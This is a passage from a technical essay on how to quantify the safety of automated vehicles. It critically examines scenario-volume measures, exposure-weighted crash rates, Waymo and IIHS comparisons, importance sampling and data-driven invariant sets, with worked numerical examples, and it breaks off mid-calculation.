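The two distributions are suspiciously close for a set of scenarios designed to be unrepresentative. The example appears to use the 1,600 scenarios as the observations of real driving, so only the prior belief can make the distributions differ. The reported distances fit this explanation, because they grow in proportion to the weight of the prior. The example shows how to do the calculation, but a real check would need independent observations, such as weather records and traffic counts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that both distributions often come from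 the same limited data, and plan to address this in later work.

### The volume of dangerous scenarios

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the share of all possible scenarios in which a given car gets into danger. Every scenario counts equally, so the method doesn't need statistics on how often each one occurs.

A scenario here consists of the starting positions and speeds, and what the other vehicles do in each 0.2-second step. The car's control rule determines everything else. Zhou and colleagues limit the number of dimensions by allowing at most three lanes and six surrounding vehicles, and by ignoring where a vehicle is within its lane. They represent a pedestrian crossing the road as a vehicle that changes lanes at zero forward speed. A new scenario begins when the car changes lanes or its set of surrounding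 vehicles changes.

In the main comparison, a scenario is dangerous if the time to collision falls to one second or less at any step. If 𝒟 is the set of dangerous scenarios and Ω the set of all scenarios, the measure is

vol(𝒟) / vol(Ω).

For one car following another, the volume can be exact under a strong assumption, that the car's acceleration is a linear function of its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap. The speeds and the gap at every later step are then linear functions of the scenario's inputs. A time to collision above η seconds means that

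d > η(v_f − v_l),

where d is the gap, v_f the speed of the following car and v_l the speed of the leader. This inequality is linear too, so it cuts the space along a flat boundary. A safe scenario has to be on the right side of one such boundary at every step. The safe scenarios therefore form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them never leaves the set. A computer can find the corners of this shape, split it into simple pieces and add up their volumes.

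The exact calculation slows sharply as scenarios get longer. For a single step, it took less than a tenth of a second and showed that 3.59% of scenarios were dangerous. For five steps, or one second of driving, it took 36 minutes and gave 6.77%. Longer scenarios exceeded the one-hour limit. Random sampling came within about 1% of the exact values and took less than a minute for five seconds of driving, where it gave 17.21%. The share rises with scenario length because longer scenarios have more time to become dangerous.

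The exact method also leaves out some emergencies, because its constraints exclude any scenario in which the linear rule would require braking harder than 4 metres per second squared.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted the linear rule to recordings of six production vehicles (A to F) using adaptive cruise control, and scored the fitted rules by random sampling. Vehicle C had the smallest share of dangerous scenarios, followed by E, D, B, F and A. Adaptive cruise control is driver assistance, so the ranking does not cover automated driving systems. The fitted rules also only approximate the cars' behaviour on recorded trips, and the cars may react differently in an emergency.

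Vehicle C's first place is odd, because its fitted rule has the shortest target following distance of the six, 0.47 seconds, or 14 metres at 30 metres per second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that C does well because it responds strongly to differences in speed. But its rule hardly responds to the gap. Being 10 metres too close changes its acceleration by only 0.01 metres per second squared. The time to collision is infinite as long as both cars hold the same speed, however close they are, so C might well have ranked lower on a measure based on following distance.

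### One per cent of the space and 30% of the driving

A volume depends on the limits the analyst sets for each dimension. For example, a moment of car-following can be described by the two cars' speeds, each between 0 and 30 metres per second, and the gap between them, up to 100 metres. If a time to collision of one second or less counts as dangerous, a gap is dangerous when its length in metres is no larger than the closing speed in metres per second. The closing speed averages 5 metres per second over all pairs of speeds, counting it as zero when the gap is growing. The dangerous gaps therefore take up an average of 5 metres out of 100, or 5% of the space. If the analyst extends the range of gaps to 200 metres, the same dangerous gaps take up only 2.5%.

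The more serious problem is that traffic is spread unevenly through the space. Suppose that steadily following another vehicle on a motorway takes up 1% of the volume but accounts for 30% of the driving. Car A fails in a tenth of that region and nowhere else. Car B never fails there, but fails in 0.5% of the rest of the space, with its failures spread evenly.

| | Share of the volume in which it fails | Share of the driving in which it fails |
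|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.1% | 3% |
| Car B | 0.5% | 0.35% |

By volume, car A looks about five times safer. On the road, it fails almost nine times as often.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the two measures give roughly the same ranking for highly automated vehicles, because good vehicles differ only in a small set of borderline scenarios. They present this as a theorem, but it holds only if those scenarios are about equally likely. In the example, a state in the motorway region is 42 times as likely as one elsewhere. Checking the condition for real borderline scenarios would require traffic statistics, which the method was meant to avoid using.

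Grid coverage has the same weakness, since tests could reach 99% of the volume and still miss the regions where 30% of driving happens. Weighting each region by how likely a vehicle is to be in it would correct this, but only with good exposure data.

### From a tested point to its neighbours

A single cell contains infinitely many states, and a test covers only a few of them. To infer anything about the others, an assessor needs a reason to believe that similar states lead to similar results.

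The simplest such reason is a limit on how fast the safety margin can change. Let m(x) be the margin in a test that starts from state x, such as the distance left when the car has stopped. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance in the state space:

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

Then the margin at a neighbouring state y is at least

m(x) − L × distance(x, y).

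This stays above zero as long as y is less than m(x)/L from x, so passing a test at x with margin m(x) shows that the vehicle would also pass at every state within that distance.

In the earlier friction example, a car braking from 20 metres per second on a dry road stops 14.5 metres short of a stationary car that was 40 metres ahead. At speeds up to 25 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds at most 3.2 metres to the stopping distance. The test therefore also shows that the car can stop in time from speeds up to 14.5 / 3.2 = 4.5 metres per second higher, or 24.5 metres per second. This is close to the actual limit of 25.1 metres per second, calculated from the physics.

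Assuming that each test also clears the points near it helps less when there are many dimensions. If every dimension is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and each test clears a ball of radius 0.1, covering a three-dimensional space takes at least 239 tests. Covering a 13-dimensional space takes at least 11 trillion, slightly more than the number of cells in the grid, because each ball fills a much smaller share of the space.

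Tests give only a lower bound on L, equal to the steepest change observed, because a steeper change may lie between two tests. In the braking example, L comes from physics, on the assumption that the car brakes immediately and as hard as it can, but whether it does depends on the software.

### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Li and colleagues tested that assumption on eight openly available automated drivers, or autopilots. Four, including Apollo and Autoware, have separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four are end-to-end systems, in which an AI model handles the whole task.

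In the simulated tests, the autopilot has to merge, change lanes or cross a junction in front of a vehicle that has priority, with a stationary vehicle on the road beyond. Moving either vehicle farther away makes the test easier, because any manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe. An autopilot that passes the harder version should therefore pass the easier one. Li and colleagues call this property "rationality".

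Five of the eight autopilots failed some tests after passing harder ones. Apollo did so in 3.9% of its lane-change tests, and all four end-to-end systems did so in one or two of the four scenario types, at rates from 1.7% to 7.3%. Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7% of its merging tests.

Some changes to the test scenarios altered the result when they should have made no difference. The end-to-end system LMDrive merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added another vehicle 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

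The most common failures occurred where an autopilot switches from waiting to going. The end-to-end system Transfuser failed in this way in 71.5% of its tests at junctions with yield signs. The margin argument is also weakest here. A car that waits keeps a comfortable margin, but one that goes in an almost identical situation may have none, and if the margin jumps at the switch, no finite L describes it.

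A related assumption is that a car that passes a test would also pass if it started from any state along the way. Li and colleagues call this determinacy. Seven of the eight autopilots lacked it even when braking, and none had it when accelerating. When Apollo started braking at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it did after slowing to that speed from 30. The Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely from a start at 5 metres per second, reaching 6.3 after 2.7 metres. When it started from that second state, with the other vehicle in the same place, it accelerated more gently and crashed.

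The most likely explanation is that the description of the state omitted something. An autopilot may carry over an earlier plan or brake command, so two cars with the same speed and position may be in different states. A cell in a coverage measure can therefore contain a passed test and a failed test with identical recorded values.

A commercial robotaxi may be much more consistent than these open autopilots were in simulation, but a developer that wants credit for untested states would have to show this.

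### Inferences that survive

The margin argument still holds wherever someone can justify L. Justifying L is most plausible within a single manoeuvre, for example once the car has begun to brake at a constant rate, and least plausible across the point where the software chooses between manoeuvres.

Li and colleagues show that a few tests can cover much of the space if an autopilot is both rational and determinate. If such an autopilot passes the hardest test that is still possible from a given starting position and speed, it will also pass all the easier ones. If braking and acceleration also vary steadily with speed, tests at a few speeds cover most of the cases in between, and an assessor can calculate how much of the space they leave uncovered. A simple braking rule with a constant rate is determinate by construction. Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how a developer could guarantee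 rationality in an end-to-end AI system.

Random sampling works in 13 dimensions as well as in three, and for an erratic autopilot as well as a consistent one, because it estimates the share of the space's volume in which the car fails without predicting the result at any particular point. If 3,000 tests drawn uniformly at random from the space produce no failure, the formula for failure-free miles gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on that share. The bound doesn't show where the failures are. If that 0.1% lay entirely within the motorway region of the earlier example, the car could still fail in 3% of its driving.

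## Failure probability weighted by exposure

To estimate risk on the road from test results, an assessor has to weight the failure rate in each condition by how much driving happens in that condition.

Divide the driving conditions into n types, so that every mile belongs to exactly one of them. Let pᵢ be the exposure to condition i, meaning its share of all the miles, and let fᵢ be the chance of a failure on a mile in that condition. The chance that a random mile falls in condition i and also ends in a failure is pᵢ × fᵢ. Since no mile belongs to two conditions, the overall failure rate is the sum

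F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ.

Exposure has to be a share of distance here because the failure rates are per mile. If the rates were per hour, exposure would have to be a share of time.

A hypothetical car averages one failure per 10 million miles on dry roads and one per 1 million miles in rain. In a city where it drives 5% of its miles in rain, it averages 1.45 failures per 10 million miles (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10). In a city where it drives 30% of its miles in rain, it averages 3.7 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10). About a third of its failures happen in rain in the first city, compared with about four-fifths in the second.

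A regulator in the wetter city could do this calculation before the first car arrived, using the two failure rates from the developer and the 30% from local weather and traffic records.

In practice, nobody knows the failure rates exactly. Suppose the fleet has driven 100 million dry miles and 1 million wet ones without a failure. The formula for failure-free miles gives upper bounds of 0.3 failures per 10 million miles in dry conditions and 30 in rain. The weighted bound is about 1.8 failures per 10 million miles in the drier city and 9.2 in the wetter one, where almost all of it comes from rain. Another million failure-free miles in rain would nearly halve the wetter city's bound, while another 100 million in dry conditions would hardly lower it.

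### When the rates do not carry over

The transfer works only if rain in the new city is as hard for the car as rain in the old, drier one, but "rain" covers everything from drizzle to cloudbursts. Suppose the car fails 5 times per 10 million miles in light rain and 30 times in heavy rain. If 80% of the wet miles in the old city are in light rain, the average there is 10, as before. If only half of the wet miles in the new city are in light rain, the average is 17.5, and the overall rate is 5.95 failures per 10 million miles instead of the predicted 3.7.

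Splitting rain into two conditions corrects this error, but it divides the test miles between them, so each failure rate becomes less certain. It doesn't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as a worn road surface or drivers who brake late.

### Matching human drivers to the same streets

The same formula applies to human drivers, and a fair comparison uses the same exposures for both. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. They drive 10% of their miles in the centre, so their average is 2.6. For a robotaxi fleet that drives 60% of its miles in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6. If the fleet has 2.8 crashes per million miles, its rate is 8% higher than the human average for the city, but half what human drivers would have on the same mix of streets.

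To make this kind of adjustment, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human record. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make the fleet look about 75% worse than it is.

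Over 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%.

The adjustment covers where people drive but not when. Human mileage is available only as an annual average, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although it acknowledges that crash rates are generally higher late at night. It also cannot separate miles driven by sober drivers from those driven by drunk drivers.

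The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), which also gives the results for each city.

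| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: reduction in injury crashes | IIHS: reduction in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase, from a small sample |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not studied |

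San Francisco is Waymo's best city by the company's own measure but one of its worst by IIHS's. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the 35% figure may simply reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes are reportable to the police. Both studies find that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers overall, but the size of the difference in any one city depends heavily on how a crash is defined.

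The table also allows a rough test of whether results from one city carry over to another. At its Phoenix rate, Waymo would have had about 38 injury crashes in Los Angeles, but its Los Angeles rate implies about 58. Chance alone would produce such a large gap only about 3% of the time. Either Los Angeles has more of the difficult conditions or the same conditions are harder there. Waymo publishes its mileage by location but not by weather or light, so outsiders can't tell which.

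Human crash rates would have poorly predicted the difference in Waymo's crash rate between cities. People have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Scaling Waymo's Phoenix rate by that factor would predict 1.9 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, almost three times the actual rate. The conditions that make people crash evidently don't always make robotaxis crash, so a regulator needs the vehicle's own failure rate in each condition.

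### Learning exposure and failure rates separately

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, treats both the exposures and the failure rates as uncertain and updates them as a fleet drives. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the initial belief about exposure with a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a tally of miles. In Popov's example, the tally for five conditions is 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, so the expected exposures are 10%, 10%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The total of 100 expresses how firm the belief is.
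2. Describe the initial belief about each failure rate with a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of failures and clean miles. The worst condition starts with 2 failures and 299 clean miles, for an expected rate of 2/301, or 6.6 failures per thousand miles.
3. After more driving, add the new miles to the exposure tally, and add the new failures and clean miles to the tally for the condition in which they occurred.
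4. Calculate F for every combination of exposures and failure rates, weighted by how probable the updated beliefs make it. This produces a probability distribution for F, from which an assessor can read the chance that F exceeds a safety limit.

Failures do not affect the exposure tally, so exposures and failure rates can come from different data. A car's exposures can come from its own trips, and its failure rates from the whole fleet. Popov also suggests that a company entering a new region could combine the fleet's failure rates with exposures estimated from human driving there. This doesn't help with conditions the fleet has never driven in, such as polar weather.

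In Popov's example, five imaginary cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. One of them drives 45 of those miles in the worst condition, which raises its expected exposure to that condition from 10% to 27.5%. Popov's inputs give this car an initial expected failure rate of 2.3 per thousand miles. After the 100 accident-free miles, the rate rises to 3.0 using the car's own data, or 2.6 using the fleet's failure rates, because the car drove in more dangerous conditions than expected.

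Another car drives only 7 miles in the worst condition, and its expected rate falls to 1.9 with the fleet's data. The fleet average of 2.5 hides the difference between the two cars. Popov proposes that a company could warn or recall only the cars whose exposures put them over the safety limit.

In a second version of the example, the car that drives most in the worst condition has two accidents, one of them in that condition. Popov writes that the fleet's estimates for the two affected conditions are still more optimistic than the initial ones. But the expected failure rates calculated from the example's inputs rise in both conditions, from 6.6 to 7.0 failures per thousand miles in the worst one.

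The method can easily understate uncertainty. It counts 100 miles through a single rainstorm as 100 independent observations. It also treats the failure rates in different conditions as unrelated, although a fault in the braking software could cause crashes in every condition. When Popov gave the initial beliefs about the rates a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the overall rate doubled, from 0.8 to 1.6 failures per thousand miles, and very high failure rates became more likely.

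Popov searched accident databases in the United States, Britain and Germany for real data to test the method, but they were not detailed enough. The annual totals that European manufacturers must report would not be detailed enough either.

### Obstacles on the road and obstacles missed

A failure rate can itself be a product of two measurements, one of the road and one of the vehicle. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, demonstrate this with a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to brake for stationary objects. Its collision rate is

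collisions per kilometre = obstacles per kilometre × probability of hitting an obstacle.

As the car approaches an object, its perception system repeatedly estimates the distance, and the car brakes when an estimate falls below a threshold. It crashes only if the system overestimates the distance every time the car could still brake in time. The probability of this depends on how closely the errors are related, which is hard to measure, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate it for the best and worst plausible cases.

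To prove that the car is safe, they assume the worst case, in which one wrong estimate means that all the others are wrong too. The extra chances are then worthless, and the collision rate is at most

λ × p,

where λ is the number of obstacles per kilometre and p is the probability of missing an obstacle on a single estimate. If there is less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres and the system misses fewer than one in 1,000, the car has less than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. If each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, the result holds with at least 90% confidence, because the chance that either is wrong is at most 5% + 5%.

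The proof that the car is unsafe assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic because consecutive estimates tend to share errors. If the car meets obstacles at rate λ, misses each with probability p on each estimate, and has m chances to brake, the collision rate is at least λ × pᵐ. For example, with one obstacle per 100 kilometres, a 10% chance of missing it on each estimate, and three chances to brake, the car has between one collision per 100,000 kilometres, if the errors are independent, and one per 1,000, if the three estimates always fail together. It certainly fails a target of one per million kilometres. The calculation can't show whether it meets a target of one per 10,000, so the developer would have to measure how the errors are related.

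Splitting the problem this way greatly reduces the driving needed. Proving a rate below one collision per million kilometres with 90% confidence by driving alone would take 2.3 million collision-free kilometres. The method of Vaicenavicius and colleagues would need 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 kilometres of road surveys, if the true obstacle density and miss rate are both half their limits. Each part would then have at least an 80% chance of proving its limit, so the chance that both succeed may be only about 64%.

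The method also allows developers and authorities to divide the work. A road authority can count obstacles without knowing anything about the car, while the developer measures missed detections and doesn't have to share its software with the authority. After a software update, the developer only needs to repeat the perception tests. If the car moves to another city, the authority there supplies a new obstacle count.

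However, the obstacles in the perception tests have to resemble those on the road. Suppose the system misses 5% of dark tyres but only 0.01% of other objects. If 1% of the test objects are tyres, the overall miss rate is 0.06%, well under the limit of 0.1%. If tyres make up 10% of the objects on the road, the miss rate there is 0.51%, five times the limit. The authority therefore needs to publish how many objects of each kind it found as well as the total, and preferably the light and weather too.

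Vaicenavicius and colleagues present the example as a teaching exercise. They assume constant friction and treat unnecessary braking as harmless, although on a real road it could cause a rear-end crash.

### Testing rare dangers more often

In a simulator, testers can make dangerous conditions much more common than they are on the road and then correct the result, a method called importance sampling. If a condition has probability p on the road and q in the test, each crash in that condition counts as p/q of a crash.

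Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one mile in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 2% of these cut-ins but never otherwise. Its crash rate is then 2 per million miles. Simulating a million ordinary miles would produce about two crashes, too few for a reliable estimate. If the tester instead puts a cut-in on half of the miles, 10,000 miles contain 5,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or 2 per million miles. Ordinary driving would take 50 million miles to produce as many crashes.

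The weights are only as accurate as the exposure data. If dangerous cut-ins are four times as common on the road as in the data, the true crash rate is 8 per million miles, and running more tests will not correct the estimate.

The method can also mislead when the tester is wrong about which conditions are dangerous. If the same car also crashes on 10 of every million ordinary miles, perhaps because it mistakes shadows for obstacles and swerves, its true rate is about 12 per million. The test includes only 5,000 ordinary miles, so there is a 95% chance that it contains no such crash and the estimate stays near 2 per million. If one occurs, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 200 per million. The estimates would average to the true rate over many repetitions, but a single test will probably give a figure that is far too low.

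### The Michigan assessment

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines importance sampling with a fixed set of tests. The University of Michigan group used both to assess Autoware.Universe, the latest version of an open-source automated driving system. The ODD was daytime city driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

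The "driver licensing test" has 14 scenarios, which represent 71.5% of the crashes in that ODD. For the cut-in scenario, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each to avoid a crash. They sorted the cases by how often human drivers brake that hard, then discarded the trivial ones and those in which no driver could have avoided a crash. The software runs each remaining case three times and fails the whole test if it collides even once.

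Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It avoided a collision in all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crossing, but failed 26 of the 33 cases in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. When an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane, it failed all 51 cases. These results show what the software cannot do, but they don't measure how often it would crash because they are not weighted by exposure.

The "driving intelligence test" estimates an autonomous vehicle's crash rate. The driving software completes laps of a simulated test track with junctions, roundabouts and other traffic. At each moment, the test program identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it more likely to do something dangerous, while the other vehicles drive normally. The program then weights the result of each lap by how probable the other drivers' actions would have been in ordinary traffic.

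After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the average human rate in Michigan of 3 per million miles. At that rate, 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have produced about 100 crashes, which is also enough for a good estimate. Importance sampling would matter much more for a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver.

Before testing the software, Liu and colleagues checked that simulated human drivers crashed at a realistic rate. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the police data. They had used the same crash data to set how often the simulated drivers make mistakes, so the match is weaker evidence of realism than a match with independent data would be.

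The simulation also gave the software the exact position of every object, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. Liu and colleagues excluded laps on which the car got stuck, although getting stuck in a roundabout was one of the faults the test found. The developers have since fixed that fault.

Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla using Full Self-Driving on the physical test track, and it passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car and five with a dummy child. This shows that outsiders can run the licensing test on a commercial car without access to its software, but ten cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

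### When a good average hides a bad condition

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a lower overall crash rate is necessary but not sufficient for acceptable safety. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus, an outcome few people would accept.

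An automated car can have fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall and still be much more dangerous in some conditions. Suppose people have one serious crash per million miles overall and 4 per million in roadworks. An automated car has 0.3 per million on ordinary roads and 40 per million in roadworks, which make up 0.5% of its miles. Its overall rate is 0.995 × 0.3 + 0.005 × 40, or about 0.5 per million. This is half the human rate, but the car's rate in roadworks is ten times the human rate there, and road workers bear much of the extra risk.

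Koopman and Widen also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which one safety feature hides the harm another part of the car causes. For example, if automatic emergency braking reduces a car's crash rate from 10 to 6 and the automated driver raises it to 9, the company can report a 10% improvement over older cars, although the same car would be safer with a person driving.

Koopman and Widen have a similar concern about blame. If other drivers keep rear-ending a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly, the robotaxi may never be at fault, but the crashes still happen. They want an automated vehicle to do better than human drivers both in the crashes it causes and in crashes overall. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars.

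Waymo also publishes separate results for some of the groups whose risk an average could hide. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The reduction is only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which account for almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The dashboard has no separate figures for children, wheelchair users or road workers.

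A regulator could answer much of the objection by setting a limit for each important condition and group as well as for the total, but collecting enough evidence would be difficult. To show with 95% confidence that the car in the example is no worse than human drivers in roadworks, a fleet would have to drive 750,000 miles through roadworks without a serious crash. Roadworks make up 0.5% of its driving, so it would have to drive 150 million miles in total. If a regulator checked 20 groups in this way, a car exactly as safe as human drivers in all of them would probably look significantly worse in at least one by chance.

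Supporters of early deployment argue that waiting for such evidence leads to avoidable deaths if the cars are already safer overall. A regulator can allow the car on the road without approving it everywhere. In the example, excluding roadworks from the ODD would give up 0.5% of the miles and reduce the overall rate from 0.5 to 0.3 crashes per million miles, provided that the car had the locations of the roadworks.

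## Sets of states the vehicle is unlikely to leave

A regulator can exclude roadworks from an ODD by name, but many dangerous states have no name, such as a gap slightly too short for the car's speed. Failure rates weighted by exposure don't locate these states, because each rate is an average over a whole condition. In 2021, Weng and colleagues proposed a method that tries to locate them. It uses a driving log to draw a boundary around the states that the car passed through safely, then calculates an upper limit on the chance that the car will cross the boundary at its next step. The boundary also encloses states that the car never visited, which makes this the most direct attempt so far to draw conclusions about untested driving from a finite log.

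### Forward invariance

A region of the state space is forward invariant if a car that starts inside it never leaves. For example, suppose a car travelling at speed v follows another at speed u, and both can brake at up to a. If the leader brakes as hard as it can and the follower responds at once, the follower needs a gap of at least

(v² − u²) / (2a).

With v = 20 and u = 10 metres per second and a = 5 metres per second squared, the required gap is 30 metres. While both cars brake at the same rate, the actual gap and the required gap shrink equally fast, so a follower that starts 35 metres behind keeps its 5 spare metres until both have stopped. The states with at least the required gap therefore form a forward invariant region, provided that the follower brakes fully whenever it has no distance to spare.

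Someone who knows the car's brakes and software can prove this. An outside tester has only observations, and no number of observations can prove that a car will never leave. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021) argues that absolute safety is "of very little practical value" as a standard for real evaluations. The alternative is to allow a small exception. Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, call a region Φ almost invariant if

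P({s in Φ : f(s) not in Φ}) ≤ ε,

where f is the rule that gives the next state. In words, if someone picks a state at random from Φ, the chance that the next state lies outside Φ is at most ε.

Weng and colleagues add the unrecorded disturbances ω to f and require that Φ contain no collision states. The car is then "ε-almost safe" in Φ. In the version posted in 2021, two years before journal publication, the definition has a misprint, with the whole state space in place of Φ. Read literally, it would make every region almost invariant, because by construction no state leaves the whole space.

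Since Φ contains no collisions, a car that crashes must leave Φ, so ε also limits the chance of a crash at the next step. However, many exits are harmless, such as when a car drops farther back than it ever did in the log.

### From a log to a shape

The analyst first chooses the variables, such as the three dimensions of car-following, and their ranges, and divides the log into trips that ended in a collision and trips that did not. The states from the collision-free trips are candidates for the safe region, but the analyst removes any that lead, through recorded steps, to a state on a colliding trip.

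This last removal probably has little effect. Two trips seldom contain exactly the same three numbers, and the published procedure does not round them, so nearly equal states count as different. The analyst therefore mostly discards the colliding trips and keeps everything else.

The next step wraps the remaining states, which are separate points, in an alpha-shape. In two dimensions, this is roughly the area that a disc of radius α cannot reach if it can move anywhere without covering a point. Wherever an empty disc can touch two points at once, a straight line between them forms part of the edge. A very large disc touches only the outermost points, so the shape resembles a rubber band stretched around them. A small disc also gets into the dents, and a tiny one slips between all the points and leaves them isolated. In three dimensions, the disc becomes a ball and the edges become triangles.

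Weng and colleagues search values of α between 0.01 and 100 for the tightest shape that contains all the points in one piece. The shape can therefore include states the car was never in, which still count as safe. If a car drives only in slow queues and on fast motorways, for example, the shape must also include states at the speeds in between.

The shape must also exclude the discarded states. If friction is not among the variables, the same point can belong to both a safe trip on a dry road and a trip that ends in a collision on a wet road, and no value of α can separate the two. Weng and colleagues report that they never had to change α to exclude discarded states.

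### Counting the steps that stay inside

A transition is a pair of consecutive states in the log. The bound on leaving Φ comes from the formula for failure-free miles, with transitions in place of miles and a small number β in place of 1 − C. After N independent transitions that stay inside, with confidence 1 − β, the chance of leaving at the next step is at most

ε = 1 − exp(ln(β) / N).

When a transition leaves Φ, the count restarts, so ε depends on where those transitions fall in the log. A fleet's log has no natural order because many cars drive at once. Weng and colleagues therefore report the average of ε over every possible order of the transitions.

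Density is the number of safe states in the log divided by the volume of the shape. Occupancy is the volume of the shape divided by the volume of the whole state space, so it lies between 0 and 1. Density depends on the units. Recording the two speeds in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes the volume about 13 times larger and the density about 13 times smaller. Occupancy, like the other volume measures, depends on the ranges.

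### The experiments

For car-following, Weng and colleagues used the highD recordings of German motorways, traffic simulated in the program SUMO, and 48 simulated braking scenarios from the European consumer test programme Euro NCAP. They set β to 0.001 throughout.

The simulations, run in SUMO, compared two settings of a standard car-following algorithm. The "close follower" stays only 0.1 seconds behind the car ahead but can brake at 9 m/s². The "distant follower" stays 4 seconds behind but can brake at only 2 m/s². Twenty cars with each setting drove for 24 hours.

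| Data | Driver | Collision-free distance | Bound on leaving, per step | Density | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | People in cars | 3,276 km | 0.00006 | 7.7 | 0.58 |
| highD | People in trucks | 552 km | 0.00030 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| SUMO traffic | Close follower | 5,726 km | 0.00008 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| SUMO traffic | Distant follower | Collided | 0.00005 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Euro NCAP scenarios | Close follower | Collided | 0.00130 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
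| Euro NCAP scenarios | Distant follower | Collided | 0.00049 | 2.5 | 0.06 |

The most useful result is that the follower with the larger safe region differed between the two simulations. In ordinary traffic, it was the distant follower, with an occupancy of 0.33 against 0.26. In the braking tests, where the car ahead behaves much more aggressively, the distant follower had the smaller region, with 0.06 against 0.20. A long gap is enough in gentle traffic, but the distant follower's weak brakes matter more when the car ahead brakes hard. The safe region therefore depends on both the car and its surroundings, and a shape measured in one city's traffic may be wrong for another's.

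Weng and colleagues also tried larger state spaces, applying the 13-dimensional description of surrounding traffic to highD and the 17-dimensional one, which adds pedestrians, to a public Waymo dataset and the default autopilot of the simulator Carla. Slices through the resulting sets can show driving habits that can't be seen from a single rate. On the German motorways, truck drivers left no more room ahead than car drivers did at the speeds examined. Below 4 metres per second, Waymo's car kept a longer gap than Carla's autopilot, though Weng and colleagues caution that the two drove in different surroundings.

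### Per step and per mile

A bound of 0.0007 sounds reassuring until one asks how long a step lasts. With β = 0.001 and N = 10,000, the bound is about 0.0007 per step. Over another 10,000 steps, the guaranteed chance of staying inside is

(1 − 0.0007)^10,000 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. For any N, the guarantee for another N steps is exactly β, if steps are independent. The guarantee falls to 50% after only a tenth of the original log, here about 1,000 steps. If the car records ten steps a second, 10,000 steps are 17 minutes of driving and 1,000 are less than two. The car may well do much better than this, but the data don't guarantee it.

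Weng and colleagues report that their bounds are mostly ten thousand times smaller than the rates the failure-free-miles formula gives for the same logs. They attribute the difference to their method's explicit description of the driving domain, but their tables suggest a simpler explanation.

Cars in highD covered 3,276 kilometres, or 2,036 miles, without a collision. At 99.9% confidence, the older formula gives

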